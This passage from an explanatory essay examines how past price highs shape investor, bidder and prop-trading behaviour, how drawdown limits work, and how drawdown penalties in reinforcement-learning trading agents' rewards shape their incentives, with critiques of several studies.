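Bargaining is harder to rule out. A board can cite the high to demand more money even if it knows the figure is irrelevant, and shareholders could sue if it accepts less. Baker and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate these motives from the psychology of the people involved. The effect was stronger in tender offers, where the bidder appeals directly to shareholders, which suggests that boards' tactics don't fully explain it. But bidders may have raised those offers because they expected shareholders to care about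 the high, whether or not shareholders did.

Purchase prices also matter, alongside past highs. *Behavioral Aspects of Merger Decisions* covers American merger offers from 1990 to 2019 and estimates the average price each target's shareholders had paid for their shares. That price affected the offer about as much as the 52-week high did, and the two effects were additive.

### What happens to prices near a high

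If many owners sell at a new high, they may hold the price down for a while even when the company is worth more. Shares near their highs should then do well later.

In *The 52-Week High and Momentum Investing*, George and Hwang (2004) ranked American shares by current price divided by the 52-week high, then compared the top 30% with the bottom 30% over the next six months. Between 1963 and 2001, the top group earned about 0.45% a month more. According to the research site Quantpedia, nearness to the high predicted future returns better than past returns did.

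These returns fit both the disposition effect and slow reaction to news. Traders may hesitate to bid a share above its old high, even when good news justifies it, because the old price makes the new one look expensive. They may also hesitate to sell a share that bad news has pushed far below its high, because it looks cheap. In both cases the price moves too little at first and keeps moving in the same direction later. George and Hwang favoured slow reaction as the explanation, partly because the gains did not reverse in the long run.

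Other evidence also suggests that investors react slowly. *Fundamental Strength and the 52-Week High Anchoring Effect* reports that investors expect little from shares near their highs, and too little when the company's finances are strong. The effect was absent among more sophisticated institutions and short sellers, who profit when prices fall. This suggests that other investors misjudge future returns, an explanation that doesn't require their attitudes to risk to change.

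In *Investor attention, psychological anchors, and stock return predictability*, Li and Yu (2012) found that the closer the Dow Jones index of large American companies was to its 52-week high, the better the stock market did afterwards. But the closer the index was to its all-time high, the worse the market did. Li and Yu interpret nearness to the 52-week high as a sign that traders have reacted too little to news, and nearness to the all-time high as a sign that they have reacted too much.

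Suppose an index stands at 95, with a 52-week high of 100 and an all-time high of 150. Both measures are favourable, because the index is close to the first high and far from the second. At a new record the two highs are the same, so the two effects work against each other. Reluctance to sell below any past high would not alone give the two measures opposite effects, so what investors infer from each high probably matters too.

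### From holding a share to wanting more risk

The studies show that past highs affect when people sell and what bidders offer. It is much less clear that being below a high makes people want more risk.

An investor who keeps a share below its peak is still exposed to it, but hasn't necessarily added any risk. Whether they have is especially hard to judge from the main Barclays results, because these come from days when the investor sold something. Someone who sells a share at a new high and keeps one below its peak may have no more money in shares than someone who does the reverse. The researchers found similar results across all days when investors logged in, but these also concern individual shares, not the riskiness of the whole portfolio.

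Beliefs about future prices can also explain why investors hold shares that have fallen. In the earlier example, a share has fallen from 100 to 90 and will go to either 80 or 100. An owner who counts losses from the peak would hold it even at slightly unfavourable odds. A cautious owner who ignores the peak, values wealth by its logarithm and has everything in this share would sell at even odds, but would hold if they thought the chance of reaching 100 was above about 53%. Slight optimism can therefore lead to the same decision as a taste for gambling, so researchers can't distinguish the two owners from a sales record.

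The extra purchases below the peak are better evidence of risk-taking, because they increase the investor's exposure to the share. But they are also the strongest evidence that investors expect the price to recover, and someone who buys because they expect a high return may be taking more risk without liking risk more than before.

Refusing a takeover bid is similarly ambiguous. A shareholder who turns down cash keeps a share whose price may fall sharply if the bid collapses. But the shareholder may be bargaining for a better offer, and may be willing to take the cash at a slightly higher price.

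The most direct evidence on risk appetite comes from *Proximity to the 52-week high and the risk-return trade-off* (2026), which compares riskier and safer shares at different distances from their highs. Investors who dislike risk pay less for riskier shares, which should then earn higher returns on average, while investors who like risk bid those shares up and earn less. The study found that riskier shares earned more than safer ones among shares close to their 52-week highs, but less among shares far below them. It concludes that investors avoid risk near the high and seek it far below.

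This evidence addresses the question more directly than the sales data do, because it compares shares by risk and not just by whether their owners keep them. The researchers also tested several other explanations and found no support for them. But they infer investors' tastes from returns, and slow reaction to bad news could produce a similar pattern. If investors underestimate how much trouble the riskiest fallen companies are in, those shares will keep falling even if nobody enjoys the risk.

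Prospect theory doesn't fully predict the pattern either. It implies caution at the peak and some appetite for risk below it, but almost none far below. If investors do seek risk in shares that have fallen a long way, the curve of the value function probably isn't the only reason. They may also like small chances of a very large gain.

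## Limits on how far an account may fall from its peak

Some investors set a drawdown limit, which is the furthest they will let an account fall below its peak. They have to sell as the price drops, while a shareholder who waits for an old high to return keeps the same number of shares or buys more.

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out the best way to do this. Their investor never wants the account to be worth less than a fixed fraction α of its peak. The investor can trade at any moment and has no end date. Without the limit, this investor would keep a constant share of the account in risky assets, however rich or poor they became. With the limit, the best plan is

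risky holdings = m × (W − αM),

where W is the account's current value and M is its peak. The floor, αM, is the lowest value the investor allows, and W − αM is the cushion. The multiplier m is larger if the investor minds risk less, or if the risky assets offer a better return for their volatility.

The table uses a drawdown limit of 20%, which makes α 0.8, and a multiplier of 2.

| Account | Peak so far | Floor | Cushion | Risky holdings | Share of account |
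|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 22% |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 110 | 110 | 88 | 22 | 44 | 40% |
| 125 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 40% |
| 110 | 125 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 18% |

The floor rises with each new peak and never comes down. An investor whose account reaches 110 for the first time holds 44 in risky assets. If the account goes on to 125 and then drops back to 110, the investor holds only 20.

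The rule works by making each loss smaller than the last. If the risky assets fall by 25%, the account drops from 100 to 90. A second fall of 25% takes it to 85 and a third to 82.5, because each one removes half of the remaining cushion. An investor who kept 40% in risky assets throughout would have 72.9 left after the same three falls, well past the limit.

In Drechsler's model, a strictly supervised manager with no outside payoff follows a rule of the same form, but only to keep the job.

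### What the rule costs

An investor who follows this rule sells after falls and buys after rises, and so loses money when prices end up where they started. Suppose an account starts at 100 with 40 in risky assets, which fall by 25% and then rise by a third, back to their old price. The investor loses 10 in the fall, cuts the holding to 20, makes back only 6.7 in the rise, and ends with 96.7. After three such falls followed by three such rises, the account stands at 91.6.

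Close to the floor, the account barely responds to a market recovery. At 81 the investor holds 2 in risky assets, so a 10% rise adds 0.2. At 80 the investor holds none, and the account can't recover unless the cash earns interest.

The rule can also lead investors to sell shares when the account reaches a new high. Suppose the account is at its peak of 100, with 40 in shares, and the shares gain 1. They are now worth 41, but the floor has risen to 80.8 and the cushion is 20.2, so the investor should hold 40.4 and sells 0.6. If the account is instead at 90, with 20 in shares, the same gain leaves the floor at 80. The cushion rises to 11, so the investor should hold 22 and buys 1 more.

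Grossman and Zhou conjectured that this reluctance to add risk at the peak would create "resistance" as the whole market approached a record high. If they are right, some of the selling at new highs can occur without regret or a belief that prices will fall back. However, many of the private investors who sell at new highs have probably never set a drawdown limit.

### Sudden falls

The guarantee depends on being able to sell before the cushion is gone. An account of 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 2 has risky holdings of 40. If those holdings suddenly fall by half, the account drops to its floor. If they fall by 60%, the account drops to 76 and the investor has broken the limit. With a multiplier of m, a sudden fall of 1/m uses up the cushion, so with a multiplier of 5 a fall of 20% is enough.

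Hsieh assumes that the investor trades at intervals and knows the worst possible return in each one. A position is then safe only if its worst possible loss, including trading costs, is no larger than the cushion. If the assets can't fall by more than 25% between trades, the multiplier can be at most 4, ignoring costs.

The weakness of Hsieh's method is that it requires knowing the worst case. He tested it on two exchange-traded funds, one holding shares in large American companies and the other holding long-term US government bonds, and treated their daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 as the full list of what could happen in a day. That list includes no fall in American shares as large as the one on 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index fell by about 20%. His limit is certain to hold only if no such fall happens again.

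Even so, sizing positions by the cushion has a large advantage over holding a constant share. Suppose an investor wants to be sure of staying within a 20% drawdown for a year, trades monthly, and believes that the risky assets can't fall by more than 25% in a month. With a constant share, losses must stay within the limit even after twelve such months, so the investor can hold only about 7% in risky assets. With the cushion rule, the investor can start with as much as 80%, because the rule reduces the risky holding after a loss.

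Hsieh proves that the best strategy of this kind earns at least as much on average as the best constant share under the same limit. In his test it earned more at every limit above zero. But an investor who starts at 80% falls to the floor after a single month at the worst return and stays there.

Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the strategy can fail to achieve the best long-run growth when trading takes place at intervals rather than continuously.

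### Later versions of the problem

*Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio* (2016) describes how researchers extended the theory. Cvitanić and Karatzas allowed for several risky assets, and Roche allowed for spending from the account. Cherny and Obłój (2011), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, covered a much wider range of markets and limits that aren't a fixed fraction of the peak. They showed that an investor can first solve the problem without the limit, then convert the answer into one that respects it.

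Some researchers have replaced the firm limit with the aim of making a large drawdown as unlikely as possible during the investor's lifetime. This can change the response to losses. Suppose a retired investor has 82, a floor of 80 and living costs of 4 a year. If the investor moves everything into cash that pays no interest, spending will take the account below the floor after six months. Only holding some risky assets offers a chance of avoiding that, so the investor may have good reason to take risk just above the floor.

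### Trading tests with a trailing limit

Proprietary trading firms traditionally traded with their own money, but many now sell tests to the public. A trader pays a fee, trades a simulated account, and passes by reaching a profit target before breaking a loss limit. Traders who pass get a funded account and keep most of the profits.

One such firm is Topstep, which says it has paid traders more than $1.4 billion. Its June 2026 sales page, *Think you can trade?*, lists the smallest test at $49 a month. The trader gets $50,000 of buying power and must make $3,000. Topstep advertises that successful traders keep 90% of their profits.

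A $50,000 Topstep account has a loss limit that starts only $2,000 below the opening balance, and this limit matters more than the $50,000. Topstep raises the limit whenever the account ends a day at a new high and never lowers it. If the trader makes $500 on the first day, the limit rises from $48,000 to $48,500, and it stays there if the trader loses the $500 on the second day. The limit stops rising once it reaches the opening balance of $50,000. Topstep checks the account throughout the day, including gains and losses on open positions, and closes all open positions if the balance falls to the limit.

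Other firms raise the limit during the day as well. *How the Trailing Threshold Works*, a help page from DayTraders.com, gives the example of a $50,000 account with a limit that starts $2,500 below the balance. If an open trade lifts the account to $52,000, the limit immediately rises to $49,500. The trader fails if the balance then drops below $49,500, even if the trade later recovers and closes at a profit. If a Topstep account rose from $50,000 to $52,000 and then fell to $49,400 within one day, the limit would still be $48,000 and the trader would still be in the test.

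Most traders fail the tests set by prop trading firms. Finance Magnates' *Only 7% of 300,000 Prop Trading Accounts Achieved Payouts* reports data from FPFX Tech, which supplies software to these firms. Among 100,000 traders at ten firms, 14% passed a test and about 7% received a payout, which averaged 4% of the account's stated size. A survey of 450 traders at one firm, PipFarm, found that 41% were profitable. TradeInformer gives pass rates of 17.7% at E8 Markets and 23% at Fintokei.

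Fees from entrants who fail can cover payouts to those who succeed. TradeInformer gives the example of FTMO, a firm that charges €540 for a test with a $100,000 account, so 1,000 entrants pay €540,000. If 7% of them each receive one payout of $4,000, the firm pays out $280,000.

### The chances of a trader without skill

Suppose a trader must gain 10 before the account falls 10 below its peak. The trader has no skill, so every available bet breaks even on average, and trading costs nothing.

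| Way of betting | Chance of success | Average loss after failure | Part of that loss past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small even bets | 37% | 5.8 | 0 |
| One even bet of 10 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| One bet that wins 10 or loses 90 | 90% | 90 | 80 |

Dividing the climb into steps shows where the 37% comes from. If the bet is fair, a trader who aims to gain 5 before losing 10 succeeds two times in three, because the smaller gain has to be more likely. The limit then rises by 5, so the trader is again 10 above it and needs another 5. The chance of making both steps is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. With n equal steps it is [n/(n + 1)]^n, which is 39% for ten steps and approaches e^−1, about 37%, as the steps get smaller.

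If the limit stayed at its starting level, small bets would succeed half the time, just like the single bet. After the first gain of 5, the trader would be 15 above the limit, and the second step would succeed three times in four. A trailing limit rises with the account, so after that gain the trader is still only 10 above it and the second step succeeds less often. The single bet avoids this because the test ends before the limit can move.

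The third bet gains 10 nine times in ten and loses 90 otherwise, so it breaks even on average (0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90). If losses stop at 10, no fair strategy can gain 10 more than half the time, because average gains and losses must balance. A trader who succeeds more often must lose more than 10, on average, after failing. The extra 40 percentage points in the last row come entirely from allowing losses past the limit.

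That makes the third bet hard to place at a firm like Topstep, which watches the account in real time, because the loss has to come from a price jump that leaves no time to sell. The bet better describes someone who sells insurance against a market crash, collecting a small premium most years and occasionally owing a very large sum. In a simulated test, nobody loses real money on the trades. Topstep's *Risk disclosure* (2025) says its traders avoid much of the risk of live markets because they don't use their own funds there.

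The second bet is easier to place if the firm updates the limit only at the end of the day. Under DayTraders.com's main rule, the limit rises as a large position gradually gains value, so even a single big trade has closer to a 37% chance of success. The trader gets the full 50% chance only if the price moves suddenly.

Topstep's test has a higher target than this example, and its loss limit stops rising once it reaches the opening balance. An unskilled trader who made many small bets, with no trading costs, would pass about 25% of the time. A single bet to make $3,000 or lose $2,000 would succeed 40% of the time, but Topstep's *Trading Combine Parameters* tells traders to keep their best day below half the profit target, which rules this out. A trader who instead tried to make $1,000 on each of three days, risking the full $2,000 each time, would pass about 30% of the time.

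This requirement therefore removes most, but not all, of the advantage of betting boldly. Topstep's cap of five standard contracts removes less of it. Five E-mini S&P 500 contracts gain or lose $250 for each point the index moves, so a trader who has bought five loses $2,000 if the index falls eight points.

The reported pass rates of 14% to 23% are all below the 25% expected from small random bets under Topstep's rules, although other firms' rules differ. Trading costs probably explain part of the gap, and some traders may give up before reaching the target or the limit. Still, these pass rates give no evidence that the typical entrant has skill.

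### When small bets are better

Traders with an edge should bet small. The next table again uses the target of 10 and the limit 10 below the peak, and compares a series of bets of 1 with a single bet of 10. Each bet pays as much as it risks.

| Chance of winning each bet | Success with bets of 1 | Success with one bet of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 24% | 48% |
| 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 52% | 54% | 52% |
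| 55% | 76% | 55% |

A small edge has little effect on one bet but adds up over many, so the firm learns more from a trader who makes many small bets. With bets of 1, the trader who wins 55% of the time passes about three times as often as the one who wins 48%, while with a single bet their chances are nearly the same. A firm that wants to find skilled traders therefore has a reason to forbid passing in one day, apart from any wish to limit payouts.

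A target combined with a loss limit can encourage caution in other settings too. *Shortermism and excessive risk taking in optimal execution with a target performance* (2025) studies a broker who has to sell a client's shares and earns a reward for reaching a performance target before a loss barrier. The broker does best by selling much faster than in the standard solution, which leaves a very low chance of hitting the barrier. The paper concludes that such pay makes the broker short-sighted but not reckless. The broker starts with the risk and can get rid of it by selling, whereas an unskilled trader who starts with cash has to take risk to reach the target.

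### Who bears the loss

Suppose an account has a peak of 100, a floor of 90 and a current value of 92. An owner who follows the cushion rule with a multiplier of 2 holds only 4 in risky assets. An unskilled trader in a test, who needs to reach 110, has a 7% chance of getting there with small even bets and a 10% chance with one bet that wins 18 or loses 2. The trader has little reason to protect the last 2, because a trader who fails loses only the chance of passing this time. At Topstep, the next monthly payment of $49 includes a fresh start with the full $2,000 of room to fall.

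These traders may be bolder than the strictly supervised manager in Drechsler's model, partly because they can restart cheaply after failing. That manager doesn't bear the investors' losses either, but would lose a valuable job and not get another. Prices in the model also move smoothly, so the manager can't make a bet that loses far more than the amount that triggers closure.

Where such bets are available, the division of losses matters most. The earlier bet, which wins 10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 90, gains nothing on average for anyone who bears all its losses. An owner with a cushion of 10 is in that position and can take at most a ninth of the bet, to win 1.1 or lose 10. A trader who pays only the first 10 of any loss can take the whole bet and gain 8 on average, while whoever pays the other 80 loses 8 on average.

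## Trading agents trained with drawdown in the reward

Developers can include a penalty for drawdowns in a trading program's objective. Some penalty formulas favour taking less risk when the program is below its peak, some favour taking more, and some make no difference. Researchers have published many such formulas but few tests that isolate the penalty's effect on a trained program.

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning. At each step, usually one trading day, the program (the "agent") receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the market and the agent's account. The agent then chooses a trade, and a formula turns the result into a reward. Training runs the agent through past prices many times and adjusts it so that trades that led to high rewards become more likely. The aim is a high total reward over time, so a trade that lowers today's reward can still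 be worthwhile. Later rewards usually count slightly less, often by 1% a step.

### Why the agent needs to observe its peak

Suppose two agents hold identical portfolios worth 90. The first agent's portfolio peaked at 100, while the second's has never been worth more than 90. If each loses 5, the first agent's drawdown rises from 10% to 15% and the second's from zero to 5.6%. A penalty on the squared drawdown rises about four times as much for the first agent as for the second. An agent that observes only prices and its current holdings can't distinguish these situations, so it has to trade the same way in both.

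In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) include the drawdown and the running peak in the state of their trading simulator. Their agent observes 13 numbers, one of which is its current drawdown. That is enough for most rewards, but an agent penalized for its maximum drawdown would also need to observe its worst drawdown so far.

Other designs penalize drawdown but don't include it in what the agent observes. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (Yerra and Allam, 2026) gives its agent 421 numbers, which include neither the drawdown nor the peak. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) also penalizes drawdown without listing it among the observations. Such agents can infer part of the missing information from market prices, since an account full of shares is usually below its peak when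 the market is. But they can't reliably distinguish a fall in their own account from a fall in the market.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) proposes a reward that includes a penalty on negative returns. This penalty depends on neither the peak nor the order of gains and losses.

### One bet under five rewards

Suppose an account has a peak of 100 and now stands at 90, after falling as low as 80. The agent can hold cash and stay at 90, take an even bet that gains or loses 5, or take one that gains or loses 15. All three leave the account at 90 on average, so their average reward would be equal if only profit counted. The table shows the average score of each choice after one step, with drawdown measured in percentage points.

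| Reward | Hold | Bet of ±5 | Bet of ±15 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty on the level of drawdown | −10 | −10 | −12.5 | hold or ±5 |
| Squared penalty on the level of drawdown | −100 | −125 | −312.5 | hold |
| Penalty only when drawdown worsens | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 | hold |
| Penalty only when maximum drawdown rises | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | hold or ±5 |
| Reward only for new highs | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | ±15 |

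The linear penalty neither encourages nor discourages the smaller bet, which either removes 5 points of drawdown or adds 5. It discourages the larger bet because a third of the possible gain lies above the old peak, where there is no drawdown to remove. The squared penalty discourages both bets because the added drawdown would increase the penalty more than the removed drawdown would reduce it. The worsening-only penalty also discourages both bets because it penalizes a deeper drawdown but does not reward a recovery.

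The smaller bet adds nothing to the maximum-drawdown penalty because the account would fall no lower than 85, which is above its old low of 80. An agent with this reward can lose another 10 before the penalty grows, and it would have more room if its earlier losses had been worse. The reward for new highs favours the larger bet because only that bet can lift the account above 100.

Under the linear penalty, the ±5 bet adds an average of 2.5 to the penalty at the peak of 100 but nothing at 90. Under the squared penalty, it adds an average of 12.5 at the peak and 25 at 90. Under the worsening-only penalty, it adds an average of 2.5 at both. A fall below the peak therefore makes a small fair bet more acceptable under the linear penalty and less acceptable under the squared penalty, but makes no difference under the worsening-only penalty.

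These results follow from the formulas, but a trained agent may behave differently because it usually earns rewards for profit as well, faces bets that aren't fair, and may not learn the best response.

### A squared penalty on the level of drawdown

Yerra and Allam call their agent DP-PPO, for drawdown-penalised PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common training method that limits how much each update can change the agent. The reward at each step is

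λ × (W − previous W)/W0 − α × d².

Here W is the account's value, W0 is its starting value and d is the drawdown as a fraction of the peak. The printed weights are 0.0001 for λ and 0.1 for α.

With these weights, a day at a 10% drawdown subtracts 0.001 from the reward, while a gain of 1% of the starting value adds 0.000001, so one such day would cancel a thousand such gains. In the main test, the agent made a profit of 190% over five years. That profit would add 0.00019 in total, less than the penalty for a single day spent 4.4% below the peak. An agent that maximized this reward would therefore keep almost everything in cash.

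Yerra and Allam trained their trading agent on 30 large Nasdaq shares from 2013 to 2018 and tested it on the following five years. Its maximum drawdown was 42.5%, compared with 36.7% for an investor who bought equal amounts of the same shares and held them. That investor also earned more, with a return of 244%. In 2022, when the shares lost 29.0%, the agent lost 38.9%.

A plausible explanation is that the code scales the gain differently from the printed formula. If it multiplied the gain in dollars by λ, a 1% gain on a $1 million account would earn a reward of 1, a thousand times the penalty for a day at a 10% drawdown, so the penalty would hardly matter. Yerra and Allam don't compare the agent with one trained without the penalty, so their results don't show what effect the penalty had, whichever way the code scales the gain.

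They expect the squared penalty to increasingly push the agent to reduce exposure as losses deepen, but it can have the opposite effect. Well below the peak, an even bet of ±5 points raises the average squared drawdown by 25, whether the account is down 10 points or 40. A sure gain of 1 point lowers the squared drawdown by 19 at 10 points down and by 79 at 40 points down. Because the added penalty from price swings stays the same while the reduction from a gain grows, an agent that can buy shares with a positive average return has more reason to hold them after a larger fall.

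Suppose the shares return μ on average over one step, with volatility σ, and cash earns nothing. The holding that minimizes the average squared drawdown at the end of the step is

holding = (M − W) × μ/(μ² + σ²),

where M is the peak. With an average return of 5% and volatility of 20%, the agent should hold 11.8 in shares when it is 10 below a peak of 100 and 23.5 when it is 20 below. The cushion rule, by contrast, makes the holding proportional to the distance above a floor, so the two respond to a loss in opposite directions. This calculation leaves out the reward for profit, which would add a constant amount to the holding for a given peak, and the small chance of passing the peak. It describes what the penalty favours, and Yerra and Allam's results neither confirm nor refute it.

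### Penalties for new losses only

Duong and Huynh penalize only increases in drawdown, so that the agent doesn't keep paying for a past fall. Their reward is

log return − λ × (increase in drawdown) − 0.02 × (w − w*)² − 0.0015 × turnover.

The log return is close to the day's percentage gain or loss. The share of the account in the risky asset is w, and a fixed rule sets its target, w*. Turnover is the day's change in w. The weight λ is normally 0.05 but varies with the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US stocks. It drops to zero when the VIX is unusually low and reaches 0.125 when the VIX is extremely high.

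This penalty is light. In normal conditions, a loss that deepens the drawdown counts about 1.05 times as much as an equal gain. The ratio is at most about 1.13. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

The fixed rule probably matters more. It sets a target position based on the market's recent trend and the VIX. The target ranges from full investment in a calm, rising market to a short position worth 80% of the account in a crisis. The final position is 60% the rule's target and 40% the agent's choice. If the agent chooses full investment when the target is zero, the third term lowers the reward by 0.0032, over six times the normal penalty for a one-point increase in drawdown.

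Duong and Huynh tested several agents on 2020 to 2022 data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Besides PPO, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), another common training method.

| Agent | Return, main run | Maximum drawdown, main run | Average maximum drawdown, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% | not applicable |
| PPO, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| PPO, linear level penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 35.5% |
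| PPO-HRAP (worsening-only penalty and fixed rule) | 27.6% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| SAC, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 4.7% |

Across the five runs, agents with the level penalty had slightly larger drawdowns on average than PPO agents trained on profit alone, and the smallest drawdowns came from SAC agents with no drawdown penalty. These results don't support the main run's suggestion that the level penalty makes the agent so cautious that it earns little. The main run also suggests that the worsening-only penalty reduces drawdown without lowering returns.

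The two sets of results also contradict each other. The main run's random seed is one of the five, so its drawdown of 9.5% should be among the five reported for the level penalty. Those five average 35.5%, with a reported standard deviation of 3.2 points, but the 9.5% value alone would make the standard deviation at least 13 points. The profit-only SAC results have the same problem. In single runs on two other index funds, the agent with the level penalty matched buy and hold exactly, so there is little reason to think that the penalty reliably reduced risk.

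PPO-HRAP's results are more consistent, but the fixed rule could account for them. As Duong and Huynh raised the rule's weight in the final position from 30% to 70% on earlier data, the maximum drawdown fell from 18.9% to 16.5%. In the test period, the agent had an average of 88% of the account in the fund when the VIX was low and 43% when it was high. The agent was responding to market conditions, and the rule doesn't depend on how far the account is below its peak. Duong and Huynh attribute the gains to the rule and the learned choices together, and don't test the same system without the drawdown penalty.

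Abbade and Costa also penalize only increases in drawdown, but they square each increase. Their reward is

[differential Sharpe ratio − η × (increase in drawdown)²] × scale.

The differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return improves a running estimate of average return relative to volatility. Its penalty for volatility squares each return, so it penalizes a sudden 10-point fall ten times as much as ten daily falls of 1 point combined. This discourages crashes much more than slow declines, even when both leave the account equally far below its peak. The penalty also depends on how often the program values the account.

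An automated search chose η and many other parameters to maximize the Sharpe ratio on data outside the training period. This goal doesn't require smaller drawdowns, and Abbade and Costa report that the chosen settings can increase drawdowns while improving the Sharpe ratio. In one of their comparisons, maximum drawdown fell from 20% to 16% when they replaced a flat fee with a more realistic model of trading costs. They didn't test the drawdown penalty separately.

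### A hard barrier

A designer can also overrule the agent's trades instead of relying on the reward. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first train an agent to imitate a blend of five trading strategies, then train it further on actual returns. Before each trade, a barrier checks a pessimistic forecast of the account's next value. In terms of the cushion, the condition is

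forecast cushion ≥ 0.9 × current cushion.

If the proposed trade would break this condition, the program replaces it with the nearest trade that wouldn't. The pessimistic forecast for each share is its average return over the past 20 days minus one standard deviation.

Suppose the peak is 100, the limit is a 20% drawdown and the account stands at 90. The cushion is 10, so the forecast loss can be at most 1. If the pessimistic forecast is a 2% fall in every share, the agent can hold up to 50 in shares. At 85 the cushion is 5 and the agent can hold only 25. The barrier therefore forces the agent to reduce its shareholdings after losses, keeping the maximum in proportion to the cushion.

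The multiplier here is 5, but it depends on recent volatility. If the pessimistic forecast were a fall of only 0.5%, the barrier would allow holdings of up to 20 times the cushion, and a sudden 5% fall could wipe out the cushion. If returns followed a bell curve, they would be worse than the pessimistic forecast on about one day in six.

Removing the barrier gives the clearest measured effect of a drawdown rule in these studies. On the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index between January 2024 and September 2025, the maximum drawdown was 18.0% with the barrier and 25.9% without it. The return was almost the same, 54.0% with the barrier and 53.0% without it. The training objective also penalizes the agent for proposing trades that break the condition, so the effect may come partly from what the agent learned and partly from the corrections to its trades.

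The barrier didn't make the strategy unusually safe, since buying and holding the same shares had a maximum drawdown of 15.9%. It also didn't always keep losses small. On Taiwanese shares, the system's average maximum drawdown was 28.4%, well above 20%, the loosest limit Orra and colleagues tested on the Dow.

Once an account has passed its limit, the cushion is negative and the condition can be met only if the forecast shows a partial recovery. Cash that earns no interest can't provide one, so the account has to hold shares whose pessimistic forecast is still positive. A rule designed to reduce risk may then increase it or be impossible to satisfy. A designer can avoid this with a separate rule for accounts already past the limit.

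### Many penalties at once

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) builds a reward from 11 components for an agent that trades currencies. Profit after costs has a weight of 1. The penalty for an increase in drawdown has a weight of 0.05 and becomes steeper once the drawdown is severe. The reward also penalizes volatility, frequent trading and heavy borrowing, among other things.

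One component of the reward penalizes martingale trading, a form of gambling for resurrection that means adding to a losing position so that a smaller recovery is enough to win back the loss. The penalty has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for adding to a winning position.

Saidd tested the reward in seven stages, starting with profit alone and ending with all 11 components. The profit-only agent earned 27.8% with a maximum drawdown of 10.5%, while the agent with the full reward earned 57.1% with a maximum drawdown of 2.3%. But results didn't improve at every stage. The return fell to 12.2% in the second stage, and the drawdown was larger in the sixth stage than in the three before it. Because the stages add components cumulatively, they don't show what the drawdown penalty contributes by itself.

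The agent with the full reward made deeper additions to losing positions than the profit-only agent, despite the martingale penalty. The average depth was 0.169, compared with 0.121. Other components of the reward may have encouraged these trades indirectly. The difference could also be due to chance, since Saidd used one random seed and measured performance on the training data. Still, penalizing a behaviour may not be enough to reduce it.

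Extra penalties can also change which strategy is best, as Saidd notes, citing a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The theorem identifies a kind of extra reward that leaves the best strategy unchanged, but drawdown penalties generally aren't of that kind. Suppose an account falls from 100 to 90 and recovers, three times in a row. If the same amount were subtracted from the reward for each point lost and added back for each point regained, the changes would cancel, leaving aside discounting. A penalty applied only when the drawdown worsens counts all 30 points lost and adds nothing back for the recoveries, so it favours an agent that avoids the dips even if it earns less.

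### Recovery, early endings and never trading

A level penalty applies to the same fall every day until the account recovers. Suppose an account has fallen from a peak of 100 to 90. If it regains 1 a day, the linear penalty is 9 after the first day, then 8, and so on, for a total of 45. If it regains 2 a day, the total is only 20. If it stays in cash at 90, the penalty is 10 a day indefinitely, which adds up to 1,000 when each later reward counts 1% less than the one before.

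If the run ends when losses become too large, the agent may score higher by losing more. Suppose the run stops at a drawdown of 20%, with no further penalty. Falling straight to 80 brings a single penalty of 20, while the ten-day recovery brings penalties totaling 45. The crash also gives up profit, but if each point of profit earns 1, it still scores higher than the recovery when the penalty for each point of drawdown is more than 0.8 a day.

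In Drechsler's terms, this agent has an outside payoff of zero, but its expected reward from continuing to trade is negative. The threat of closure, which makes a well-paid manager more careful, therefore makes this agent less careful. A designer can fix this by adding a penalty for ending early that is at least as large as the loss the agent would avoid.

Saidd's reward includes a large penalty for forced liquidation, with a weight of 2, but the program limits the total reward at each step to between −1 and 1. If a liquidation counts as one unit, the limit halves the penalty, and any further loss in that step doesn't lower the reward. This gap follows from the formula, but Saidd doesn't report an agent that exploited it.

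An agent at its peak can avoid every drawdown penalty by never trading, so it has a reason to trade only if the expected profit outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose shares return 8% a year with volatility of 16%, cash earns nothing and prices follow a random walk. An investor who holds the shares gains about 0.027% a day in the long run and is, on average, about 16% below the peak. A linear level penalty with a daily weight of 0.0017 would cancel that gain. A worsening-only penalty would need a weight of about 0.08 to do the same, because it penalizes each fall only once. Duong and Huynh's normal weight of 0.05 is below that threshold, but their maximum of 0.125 is above it.

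Under a level penalty, an agent whose peak is 100 incurs no penalty for staying in cash at 100, but it is penalized every day it stays in cash at 90. A penalty strong enough to keep the agent out of the market at its peak can therefore push it into the market after a loss. A worsening-only penalty doesn't create this incentive, since staying in cash incurs no penalty at either value.

A trained agent has come close to never trading even though its reward had no drawdown penalty. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) describes an agent that continually offers to buy and sell at prices it sets. When its reward was realized profit alone, it repeatedly earned zero, apparently because its prices discouraged anyone from trading. An agent that was also penalized for excess stock and low cash earned more, so a suitable penalty can reduce inactivity.

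### A reward for new highs in a video game

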